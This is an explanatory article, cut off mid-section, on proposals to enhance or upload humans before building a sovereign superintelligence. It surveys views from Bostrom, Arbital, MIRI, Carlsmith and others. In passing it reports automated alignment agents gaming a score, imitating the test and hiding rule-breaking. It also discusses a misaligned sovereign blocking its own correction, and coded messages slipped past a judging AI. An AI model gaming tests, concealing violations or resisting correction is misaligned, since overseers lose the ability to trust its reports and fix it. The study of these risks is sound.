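# Human Intelligence Enhancement and Brain Uploading as a Step Between Task-Limited AI and a Sovereign Superintelligence

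## What the plan proposes

Human intelligence enhancement means any method of improving people's ability to think, from drugs to changes in the genes of embryos. Brain uploading, which nobody has yet done, means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Several authors who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that engineers will one day be able to build a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human at almost every mental task. They doubt that present-day researchers could solve the alignment problem, which means giving such an AI goals that match what people want, and knowing that they have succeeded. So they propose that smarter humans, or uploaded ones, should decide whether and how to build a superintelligence. The proposal has no established name, but it can be called the "enhancement-first plan."

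### Task AI and sovereign

A task AI carries out orders of limited scope, while a sovereign pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. For example, a laboratory might order a very powerful task AI to find a cure for one kind of cancer. The AI would work out a treatment, hand it over and stop. If the laboratory instead told the same AI to make the future go well, the job would never end, and the AI would have to decide which diseases or wars to deal with first and what "well" means where people disagree.

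The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the task AI a genie. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought the line between the two was not sharp because each could more or less fill the other's role. A genie might be ordered to act as a sovereign, and a sovereign might have obedience as its goal. The two differ much more in how people keep control of them than in how powerful they can become.

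The plan starts with a task AI because it may be easier to make safe than a sovereign, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why. (Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders; AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that is competent across most kinds of mental work.) First, a task AI can ask its users questions before and during the job, provided it recognises that something is ambiguous. Second, its builders can limit its powers to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, the job is limited in space, time and effort, so it has an end. This helps only if the AI's goal can be fully met, because an AI that counts a cure as better the more effort it spends on it has no reason to stop. Fourth, the instructions are shorter. It is hard to specify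 "cure cancer" so that no patient dies of the cure, but it is probably harder to specify everything that people value.

Arbital says that choosing a task AI might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The choice also creates what Arbital calls moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, but the owners of a task AI face it every time they use the system, because they can always give it another order. The enhancement-first plan limits this temptation because the owners would need to give only a few orders before handing the large decisions to someone else, but it still depends on them doing so.

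In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the distinction between a genie and a sovereign adds much safety. He argued that a genie needs people to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. An AI that predicted what its users would say could skip most of this consultation, and he expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky replied that he put more than 50% probability on a sovereign being much harder to build. He also gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in getting an AI to do any specified thing, which would make a sovereign only about 1% harder. The plan depends heavily on which of these is right. In the second case, anyone who could build a task AI fit to work on human brains could nearly build a safe sovereign too, so enhancing humans first would avoid little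 of the difficulty.

### Four steps, two versions

Put together, the plan runs like this:

1. Someone builds a task AI able to do advanced science, at a time when no sovereign exists.
2. The task AI, or a treaty, keeps rival projects from building a superintelligence in the meantime.
3. Scientists or the task AI produce people much more able than anyone now alive, or upload able people and run them at high speed.
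4. Those people decide whether to build a sovereign and, if they choose to, design it.

The plan's four-step sequence joins actions that Arbital's *Pivotal act* lists as alternatives. A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which in practice means one that settles the danger from AI or greatly improves the odds. (Until late 2021 the usual term was "pivotal event", which also covered catastrophes.) One candidate on Arbital's short list is human enhancement strong enough that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. The others are things a task AI might do: upload humans and run them at speeds closer to an AI's, prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, or build molecular machinery that leads straight to one of the other entries.

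Arbital also gives an example in which a task AI can design molecular machines but isn't permitted to model human minds in detail. Its operators order it to build a device that scans brains and runs them fast with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thought takes less than four days. This would not save the world by itself, because the researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem. But they would no longer be racing everyone else at equal speed, and they would have time to check their work.

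Arbital compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Uploading the researchers might raise the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, though the dealing would continue. These figures are meant to illustrate the idea of a pivotal act and are not estimates.

This example is the AI-assisted version of the plan, because a machine does the difficult science. In the moratorium version, governments enforce a halt on building more capable AI, and human biologists and neuroscientists do the enhancement work. That version doesn't need step 1, and diplomats and inspectors carry out step 2.

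The AI-assisted version requires people to align a very powerful AI well enough to trust it with human brains before anyone smarter can help them. The moratorium version avoids this requirement, but states would have to maintain the halt until the biological work is done, which for some routes means decades. The versions can overlap, since a moratorium might allow narrow AI tools for biology.

### From AI first to humans first

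Some of the plan's best-known advocates first favored building smarter-than-human AI directly. In an early planning document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that AI is easier to develop than intelligence enhancement and named 2010 as the target date. In 2000 he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their aim, according to MIRI's mission and strategy update (2024), was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

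Eliezer Yudkowsky preferred to work on AI directly. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans arrived and built a safe AI before anyone else got the chance. He argued that waiting for them could be fatal if building a thinking machine proved easier than enhancing a human mind, much as building an airliner is easier than inflating a bird to the same size. He said he might change jobs if some method of augmentation proved easier and safer than AI.

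The opposite case, a nearly complete form of the moratorium version, appeared on the forum LessWrong in July 2011. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Wei Dai (2011) proposed increasing the number of geniuses ("von Neumann level, or IQ 180 and greater", after the mathematician John von Neumann) through cloning or embryo selection, in which parents choose among IVF embryos by genetic prediction. Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant AI work until the children had grown up and become researchers. He also mentioned drugs, brain surgery, and copying brains into software before improving them there.

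An early form of the AI-assisted version also appears in the comments on Dai's post, where one commenter suggested that a mathematical problem-solver with no goals of its own could help design the machinery for uploading. Dai reported that an acquaintance, Justin Shovelain, had independently written a draft with much the same argument, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed.

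Three years later, Bostrom's book supplied the terms "genie" and "sovereign", and Arbital connected them to enhancement and uploading. MIRI says that until recently it had much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI than in an international halt, because the obstacles to a halt were so obvious. In its January 2024 update, MIRI said it had changed its mind because technical progress had been disappointing, while the public and policymakers had responded to the danger better than it expected.

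According to two footnotes to the update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had earlier led MIRI, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would instead pursue enhancement, for example by uploading, and let smarter successors work on alignment. Soares adds that regulators would struggle to tell when general AI research had become safe to resume, whereas the criteria for success in enhancement or brain emulation are much clearer. MIRI nonetheless planned to continue its own technical alignment research, though its staff differed in how hopeful they were about it. In an end-of-year message that December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier AI research.

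Yudkowsky and Soares, the most prominent advocates of enhancement, discuss it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an entry in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They envision many researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, working for years or decades. They write that even these researchers probably could not design a safe superintelligence quickly during an arms race, so enhancement is no substitute for a shutdown. They think carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up enhancement. They currently consider enhancement the most promising course for humanity after a shutdown, but they call it very uncertain and ask readers who dislike it to support the shutdown anyway.

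There is some funding for this work, but not much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, planned a themed round of $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT and advises on the round, described the projects he hoped to see.

### How much smarter

Most of these authors use IQ to express the size of the change they want. Test makers scale IQ scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, each further step above the average is much rarer than the one before.

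| Standard deviations above average | IQ | Roughly one person in | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 2 | 130 | 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 trillion | 0.01 |

The figures in the lower half of this table come more from arithmetic than from measurement. A test maker who calibrates a test on 2,000 people will probably find two or three who reach 145 and nobody who reaches 160. An "IQ of 190" is therefore a position on a theoretical curve, and no ordinary test could confirm that someone had it.

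IQ tests measure how well a person does on puzzles, vocabulary, memory and speed tasks compared with others of the same age. People who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on the rest, and the score summarises what those results have in common. The score is a ranking, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as clever as the average person.

Benson-Tilsen would also like to amplify traits that IQ doesn't capture, including wisdom, strategic ability, empathy and sanity. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though one that scientists can measure and that he thinks is sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the ability to notice that one's own clever idea is wrong. IQ tests don't measure that ability, which is a real gap in a plan whose progress people would track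 largely by IQ.

Strong enhancement makes people clearly more capable than the most capable people alive, and weak enhancement is anything less. Benson-Tilsen aims for many people to be seven standard deviations above average, a level at which, based on the table, we would expect to find nobody. He would go no further because every additional change to the process that makes a human being carries risk. In his text for the 2026 grant round, he describes the goal more loosely, as enabling people to be "geniuses or world-class geniuses".

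Arbital gives two examples to mark the lower boundary of what counts as pivotal. An extremely expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. It would raise the IQ of about nine people in ten but would not change that of the smartest people.

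Dai's proposal is weak enhancement by the definition above, though its scale makes it an awkward fit. On the normal curve, about one person in 20 million has an IQ of 180, or some 400 people worldwide. Producing thousands more would change science enormously, but it would not raise the upper limit of human intelligence.

### What counts as an upload

The IQ scale cannot measure what uploading adds. Fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would finish any timed test very early, but each would have the same thoughts as before, only sooner. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, and Benson-Tilsen both describe enhancement as a further stage. Researchers would scan the brain, load the result into a computer, then improve the processes that run there. An uploaded mind could be easier to improve than a living one, since researchers could inspect all its internal workings, copy it,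 and test one change at a time.

A whole brain emulation, as the technical term has it, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. By a brain simulation, neuroscientists usually mean something more generic, which they can build from average numbers of each type of cell and typical rules for which cells connect to which. Such a model may show lifelike electrical rhythms and be useful for testing a theory, but it has no person's memories and doesn't reproduce anyone who could be consulted about building a sovereign.

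An emulation needs one individual's connectome, the map of the neurons and the connections between them, together with the strength and type of each connection. It also needs the update rules by which neurons and connections change with experience. A copy without these rules might wake up and recognise its family but be unable to learn anything new, which would make it useless for research that takes decades.

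A partial brain emulation would fall between a generic model and a person. It would reproduce some of the brain's useful mechanisms, such as how it learns to recognise patterns, without reproducing any person. It might be very capable, but it would lack the known character and loyalties that are the reason for trusting an uploaded person with the decision.

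## The argument for letting smarter humans decide

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen each defend parts of an argument that runs like this:

1. A sovereign must be right the first time.
2. Present-day humans are too often wrong about hard new problems.
3. Greater intelligence makes such errors rarer.
4. Enhanced humans start out with human values.
5. So enhanced humans should decide whether and how to build a sovereign.

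The fifth step follows from the first four only if there is time to enhance people before someone builds a sovereign and there is no better candidate for the work, such as an AI that does alignment research.

### One attempt, judged in advance

Engineers usually make a new kind of machine safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. This wouldn't work with a sovereign, because one with the wrong goals could stop its makers from fixing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make a similar point about any sufficiently advanced AI in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Researchers can't safely test such a system where it could do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the system itself.

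Weaker AI systems often fail, mostly without disaster, and developers learn from those failures. The need to be right the first time therefore applies to the last step, from systems that people can still switch off to one they can't. Nobody knows how different that step will be from the earlier ones. People who expect the difference to be small have less reason to wait for smarter humans.

The evidence that humans judge badly in advance is mostly historical. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example but add that physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test, while researchers in fields such as psychology correct their errors less well. The history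 suggests that people are unreliable until experiments correct them, but it doesn't establish that they can't solve hard problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the alignment problem is unsolvable either. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that present-day researchers' belief that they have a solution is only weak evidence that they do. Suppose, for illustration, that one alignment proposal in a hundred would work, and that expert reviewers approve 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, they would approve 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, so an approved proposal would have about an 8% chance of working. To raise that chance to 90%, the reviewers would have to approve only about one in a thousand bad proposals, instead of one in ten. Smarter people who only produced more proposals of the same quality would not raise that chance.

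Some critics reply that alignment is a young and poorly funded field, so its slow progress proves little about human limits. They have a fair point about ideas, since more money could produce more of them. It would also pay for more reviewers to check those ideas, but the reviewers could all share the same blind spot.

### Whether smarter people make fewer errors

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do this ought to feel different from only seeming to know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a weakness of current humans, not a law of nature. They think enhanced researchers might notice when they were rationalising or favouring evidence for their own theories. Such researchers might eventually never expect a clever-sounding idea to work when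 it would fail. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would know how confident to be.

The argument's main example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a small amount of evidence, decades before anyone could observe its effects on satellite clocks. This shows that a person can sometimes get a very difficult question right without much trial and error. But it is one success, picked with hindsight. Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked, and Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy. Even the ablest people in history could have great ideas and still fail to recognise bad ones, so a method of enhancement might increase the first ability much more than the second.

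A broader objection is that intelligence isn't the same as judgement. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who saw "little empirical evidence" that greater intelligence would lead to a better world through wiser decisions and useful inventions. Another critic of the plan has suggested that better organisations could correct for overconfidence, if that is the problem. For example, a laboratory could pay outsiders to attack every safety claim, and go on only when the outsiders had no objections left. It could start now with its current staff, although its managers would still need to recognise which objections were sound.

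In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen treats judgement and wisdom as difficult cognitive tasks, at which people would probably improve with more brainpower, with no clear upper limit. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He thinks that even values depend partly on understanding, which someone has to work out first.

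Benson-Tilsen accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when a danger seems near and concrete. If someone approaches you with a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive person, you recoil even though you can't see the virus, because you understand infection well enough for the danger to feel real. He expects smarter researchers to feel the same way about an unsafe AI.

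His example supports a weaker conclusion than the plan needs. Most people fear the needle because someone taught them about infection, so education might explain some of what he attributes to intelligence. He also gives no measurement of how much judgement improves as IQ rises, and the improvement could be slight.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also gives what he jokingly calls a three-line proof: making people less smart would not reduce existential risk, and it is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

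The argument applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which they designed to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as average intelligence, whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible values can be local optima, so they need to explain why the present one is. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their opinion.

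Bostrom and Ord support the diagnosis with experiments. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

They consider four ways in which an opponent of enhancement might pass the test:

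- Evolution may already have found the best value. They reply that abstract reasoning matters more now than it did on the savanna, and that plentiful food and modern obstetrics have made large brains less costly.
- The change itself may be expensive, as with schools that would have to rewrite their lessons. They reply that society would pay this cost once and keep the benefit.
- The consequences may be dangerously uncertain. They reply that they may also be unexpectedly good, and that smarter people could protect themselves better against other dangers.
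- We may have no duty to create people whose lives go better. They reply that existing people would gain too, for example from new cures.

They then offer a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would exactly offset the harm. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become smarter than before. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that it is then hard to see why it would be bad to reach the same result by taking the therapy if there had never been any poison.

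This is a good argument against a vague feeling that human intelligence is fine as it is, but it gives weaker support to the enhancement-first plan. Someone who fears that able people will build dangerous AI sooner can say, without bias, that a slightly less able humanity would be safer from AI, though Benson-Tilsen denies this. Bostrom and Ord allow for such answers. They concede that the view of Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

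Bostrom and Ord also say in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes for would be a very large change. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) identifies another way to meet the burden of proof and concludes that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed. Even if the test showed that a smarter population would be better off, it would not follow that a small group of enhanced people should decide for everyone else.

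### Good outcomes need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen has a more specific reason to expect extra intelligence to do more good than harm. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than drawing useful power from it. In his view, an AI that kills everyone also takes fewer ideas to build than one that benefits people. Its builders can make many attempts and learn from each one that doesn't kill everyone, whereas the builders of a safe AI get only one attempt and have to rely on theory. So he thinks more brainpower helps the builders of safe AI more.

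The conclusion depends on whether dangerous or safe AI becomes possible first. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 10 more ideas, a safe one needs 30, and researchers have one useful idea a year. The dangerous AI becomes possible in 10 years and the safe one in 30. If smarter researchers have two ideas a year, those times fall to 5 and 15 years. The gap shrinks from 20 years to 10, which is valuable, but the dangerous AI still comes first. To change the order, someone would have to halt the dangerous work or direct most of the extra talent towards safety.

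Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger if some of the ideas needed for a safe AI are beyond present-day people, however long they work. In that case, enhanced people would eventually find ideas that unenhanced people never could, and a halt to AI development without enhancement would only postpone the problem. No one has shown that such ideas exist. Benson-Tilsen presents the essay as the first half of a case, with the arguments against to follow, and discloses that he works on enhancement himself.

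### Starting with human values

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have nearly the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive share other people's basic social motives. Engineers would have to build such motives into an AI and check that they had succeeded. Enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

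Enhanced people would start with ordinary human values, which a large change might alter. Even unaltered, those values may not be safe enough. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests that we live comfortably beside other people largely because society limits what any one person can do. Humans have no long record of refusing to seize power when they had a good chance of success. Carlsmith wouldn't assume that enhanced people were safe if they had the same opportunities to take control as an advanced AI. He adds that humans may be fairly nice but are not especially willing to let others switch them off or modify them.

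Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic at the start, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. That is an argument for careful supervision by unenhanced people, which would become harder as the gap in ability grew.

The last step of the argument also combines the question of how to build a sovereign with the question of whether to build one. Enhanced researchers might be the best people to answer the first question, but the second depends partly on what risks everyone else is willing to accept. A high IQ doesn't give the researchers the authority to decide that for others.

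### Why enhanced humans would not win a race

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another entry in the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No." They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before racing cars existed, even with a twenty-year head start.

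They say the same about brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine. A screen already delivers words to the brain efficiently through the eyes. To do better, a device would have to connect new knowledge to what a person already thinks and believes, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores either. If they learned how, an AI could probably use the same advantages thousands of times faster.

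Critics sometimes use this point against the plan. They ask why a person with an IQ of 200 should be any better at controlling a machine with an "IQ" of 2,000 than an unenhanced person, who couldn't do it. The usual answer is that enhanced researchers would design the machine's goals before it existed, so that nobody would need to control it. This is a good answer if the design can be finished before any such machine exists, but the researchers would still have to predict the behavior of something much more able than they are. They might find general principles that hold at every level of ability, but at present this is only a hope.

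The plan therefore still needs the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares call for.

### Enhancement among other waystations

Carlsmith's essay treats access to enhanced human labour as one of several possible "waystations", his word for intermediate goals that would make the rest of the way to safety clearly easier. Others include a global pause in AI development, AI systems that do alignment research, a narrow "scientist AI" that helps to develop whole brain emulation, mathematical proofs that an AI is safe, and much better methods of seeing what goes on inside an AI.

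Carlsmith judges a waystation by how much it improves people's ability to build more capable AI safely, to tell how dangerous a system is, and to hold back from building it. Enhanced people might help with the first two, but holding back depends mostly on governments and companies, which have to do it before the enhanced people are ready. Carlsmith thinks people can work towards several waystations at once, and he is most interested in automated alignment research.

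### Having AI do the research

The main alternative to enhancing humans first is to build AI systems about as good as the best human alignment researchers and have them work out how to align more capable systems. This was the goal of OpenAI's former "superalignment" team. The forum post *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but thought it very important that the company had stated one.

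When Yudkowsky wrote online that humanity should "back off and augment", one commenter replied that this was "basically OpenAI's alignment plan, but worse." Both plans leave the alignment problem to a smarter human or AI without explaining how it would be solved. Another critic argued that AI systems would be easier to supervise than enhanced people, since developers could watch and restrict AI systems in ways that would be unacceptable with humans.

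Defenders answered that enhancement starts with people who already have roughly the right values and makes them more intelligent, which is a task for biologists, while the other plan has to give the right values to machines that are already intelligent, which nobody knows how to do. One defender added that a chatbot may give helpful answers for reasons unrelated to caring about people, and that those reasons could lead to very different behaviour in a more capable system. Machines are easier to restrict, as the critics say, but restriction is useful only if the supervisors can tell good research from bad, and doubt about human judgement is what led to the enhancement-first plan.

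*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that the AI route should come first. An AI that equals the best human researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if unaided humans could align a superintelligence, they could also build the automated researcher, and then align the superintelligence faster with its help. Carlsmith divides the work by how easily people can check it. Some tasks aim to improve a number, some resemble normal science, where experiments and proofs settle most disputes, and some are "conceptual", meaning people can check an answer only by thinking about whether it is right. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds and hopes that progress there would help with the third.

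The newest results concern the kind of work that is easiest to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small language models. The research comes partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Five agents at a time worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined several tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the results on all of them.

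The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved the models' results on a test that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

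The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, while others imitated the test in their training data or hid that they had broken a rule.

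These results weaken the claim that all alignment research is beyond present-day AI. They don't test the harder claim about aligning a sovereign, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing tests can measure. No such test exists for whether a sovereign would keep good goals after becoming much more capable than its makers.

Bowkis and colleagues explain how automated research could go wrong there even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards the systems for work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. Their mistakes may also look unlike human mistakes. Copies of one model share blind spots, so a hundred studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one, and the number of studies makes this hard to notice. Some arguments may also be too difficult for any human to follow.

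Enhanced humans would have some of these problems too. Their mistakes would probably look more familiar, and people who grew up separately would share fewer blind spots than copies of a model, though copies of a single upload would share nearly all of them. Unenhanced people still couldn't check an argument beyond their understanding, whether it came from an enhanced person or a machine. Under the enhancement-first plan, they would trust a person's motives instead of a machine's reasoning, which helps only if the person is also right.

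AI systems may also speed up dangerous work before they can do safety work well. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay observes that developers can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and try again after failures, while alignment researchers have only fallible human judgement to go by. The forum post *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares the approach to that of rocket builders who need a material that can survive burning fuel and count switching from maple to oak as good progress. The post's best defence of the approach is that if careful companies don't try it, a less careful one will build superintelligence anyway. That defence would be much weaker under an enforced moratorium.

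Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement, but he thinks it unwise to count on a long pause or a rapid route to emulation. Biological enhancement would be slow to develop, and the people it produced would still work at human speed. He would turn to enhanced humans if even a large amount of research at the level of the best human experts were not enough. In that case, automated researchers might still find evidence that the problem was too hard for them, which could help persuade governments to stop.

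## What the limited AI would have to do

In the AI-assisted version of the plan, people could order a powerful task AI either to help biologists find safe ways to raise intelligence or to scan a brain and run it, and then use what the AI produces. The second task requires far more knowledge, gives the AI far more access to the physical world, and leaves people fewer ways to catch a mistake.

### Helping biologists

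For the first order, the AI would need to know genetics, cell biology and how a brain grows. The research areas in *SFF's HSEE grant round* suggest the range, and include statistical genetics, cell engineering, chromosome engineering and brain interfaces. The AI could look for genetic variants associated with higher test scores without understanding how clever people think.

"Safe" would be the hardest word in the AI's instructions to define. If a treatment added ten IQ points but made people colder towards their children, an AI that tracked only IQ, blood pressure and tumours would report a success. Biologists would have to decide beforehand which changes in temperament counted as harm and how to measure them.

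The AI could supply a ranked list of genes or a laboratory protocol, and people would decide what to try and do the laboratory work. It would need no robots, bank account or internet connection. The biologists should still read its protocols with some suspicion, because the AI could affect the physical world through anyone who follows its instructions exactly.

People could check the results without trusting the AI, by testing them like any new treatment, first in cells, then in animals, then in a few volunteers. But it would take at least about twenty years to see how an altered embryo turns out as an adult, and tests in mice can't show whether a person's judgement has improved.

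Some errors would still get through. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that when adults grow new nerve fibres after a brain injury, the fibres sometimes make things worse, and that misconnected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons. Doctors would probably notice if a treatment did this to its first patients, but if it caused psychosis at thirty, they might not find out until thousands of children had received it. A slight change of character could be worse for the plan than either, because the 
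patients would be the ones deciding about a sovereign.

### Scanning a brain

To carry out the second order, the AI would have to know how to record a brain in great detail, how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and how they change as a person learns. Neuroscientists don't know much of this yet, so the AI would have to discover it. It would also have to act in the physical world. In Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, the AI can build and use molecular machinery, and a system with permission to do that could make many things besides a brain scanner. The AI would also need access to the copies, at least until they worked.

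Relatives could talk to the upload and psychologists could test its memory, but reading its program would tell them little. An essay in the journal The New Atlantis argues that a low-level simulation of a complex system is as hard to understand as the system itself, so a perfect copy of a brain would be as hard to understand as the original.

The high speed would make an undetected error worse. At 10,000 times normal speed, a mental illness that takes ten years to develop would appear in under nine hours. If the operators used the same procedure on all fifty researchers, all fifty might have the same fault and struggle to notice it in one another before going on to design a sovereign.

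### How accurate is accurate enough

In the Arbital entry *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how anyone could tell a task AI what counts as a good enough copy of a brain. A test can't require the upload to do exactly what the person would have done, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two copies that began alike are thinking different things.

He starts from what people want the copy for. He calls a simulation S of the real brain's thinking D "adequate" if using S in place of D would change the expected value of the results by no more than some small amount, epsilon. Among fifty copied researchers working on alignment, one that had forgotten a few phone numbers would still be adequate, but not one that no longer cared whether its proofs were right. But the AI has to know what people value to apply this definition, and one reason for building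 a task AI was to avoid having to teach it that.

Yudkowsky therefore hopes for a simpler and stricter standard, which he calls "faithful". It would rule out a slightly wrong serotonin level that turns an upload into a psychopath, but also many changes that nobody would mind. It would still have to allow shortcuts, since a program that tracked every quark would never run fast enough to be useful. He suggests that the AI check individual neurons and the synapses between them, up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, which are small cylinders of brain tissue that each contain thousands of neurons. If every small piece behaves properly, with luck the whole brain will too.

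Small errors can add up, though. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses and the simulation gets each one wrong by one unit. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 million units, the square root of 100 trillion. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 100 trillion units, ten million times as large. Testing one synapse at a time would give the same result in both cases.

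The AI could also check the average error, but errors that average out over the whole brain might still push every cell involved in fear in one direction. There are countless ways to group the cells, so someone has to say which groupings matter. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also "computes" whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times, which nobody wants to preserve.

In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, a commenter proposed a contest. One AI builds the simulation, and an equally able AI tries to tell it from the real thing by its inputs and outputs. If the second AI can't, the simulation passes. Yudkowsky called this a promising approach and thought that the problem might prove manageable. He also listed ways in which it could fail:

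- The AI might in effect manage not to know about differences that were inconvenient.
- A limited AI can't compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains. Its tests on cortical columns might miss differences between neurons that add up to an 80% chance of schizophrenia.
- An equally able AI might always be able to spot the simulation, especially one with enough shortcuts to run fast. Good and bad copies would then fail alike.

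The commenter added the opposite danger, that a bad simulation might pass. For example, someone could hide a coded message in the upload's output that no equally able judge would find. So the contest may be a useful part of a test, but it isn't yet a definition that anyone could safely use in an order to the AI.

### An AI forbidden to model minds

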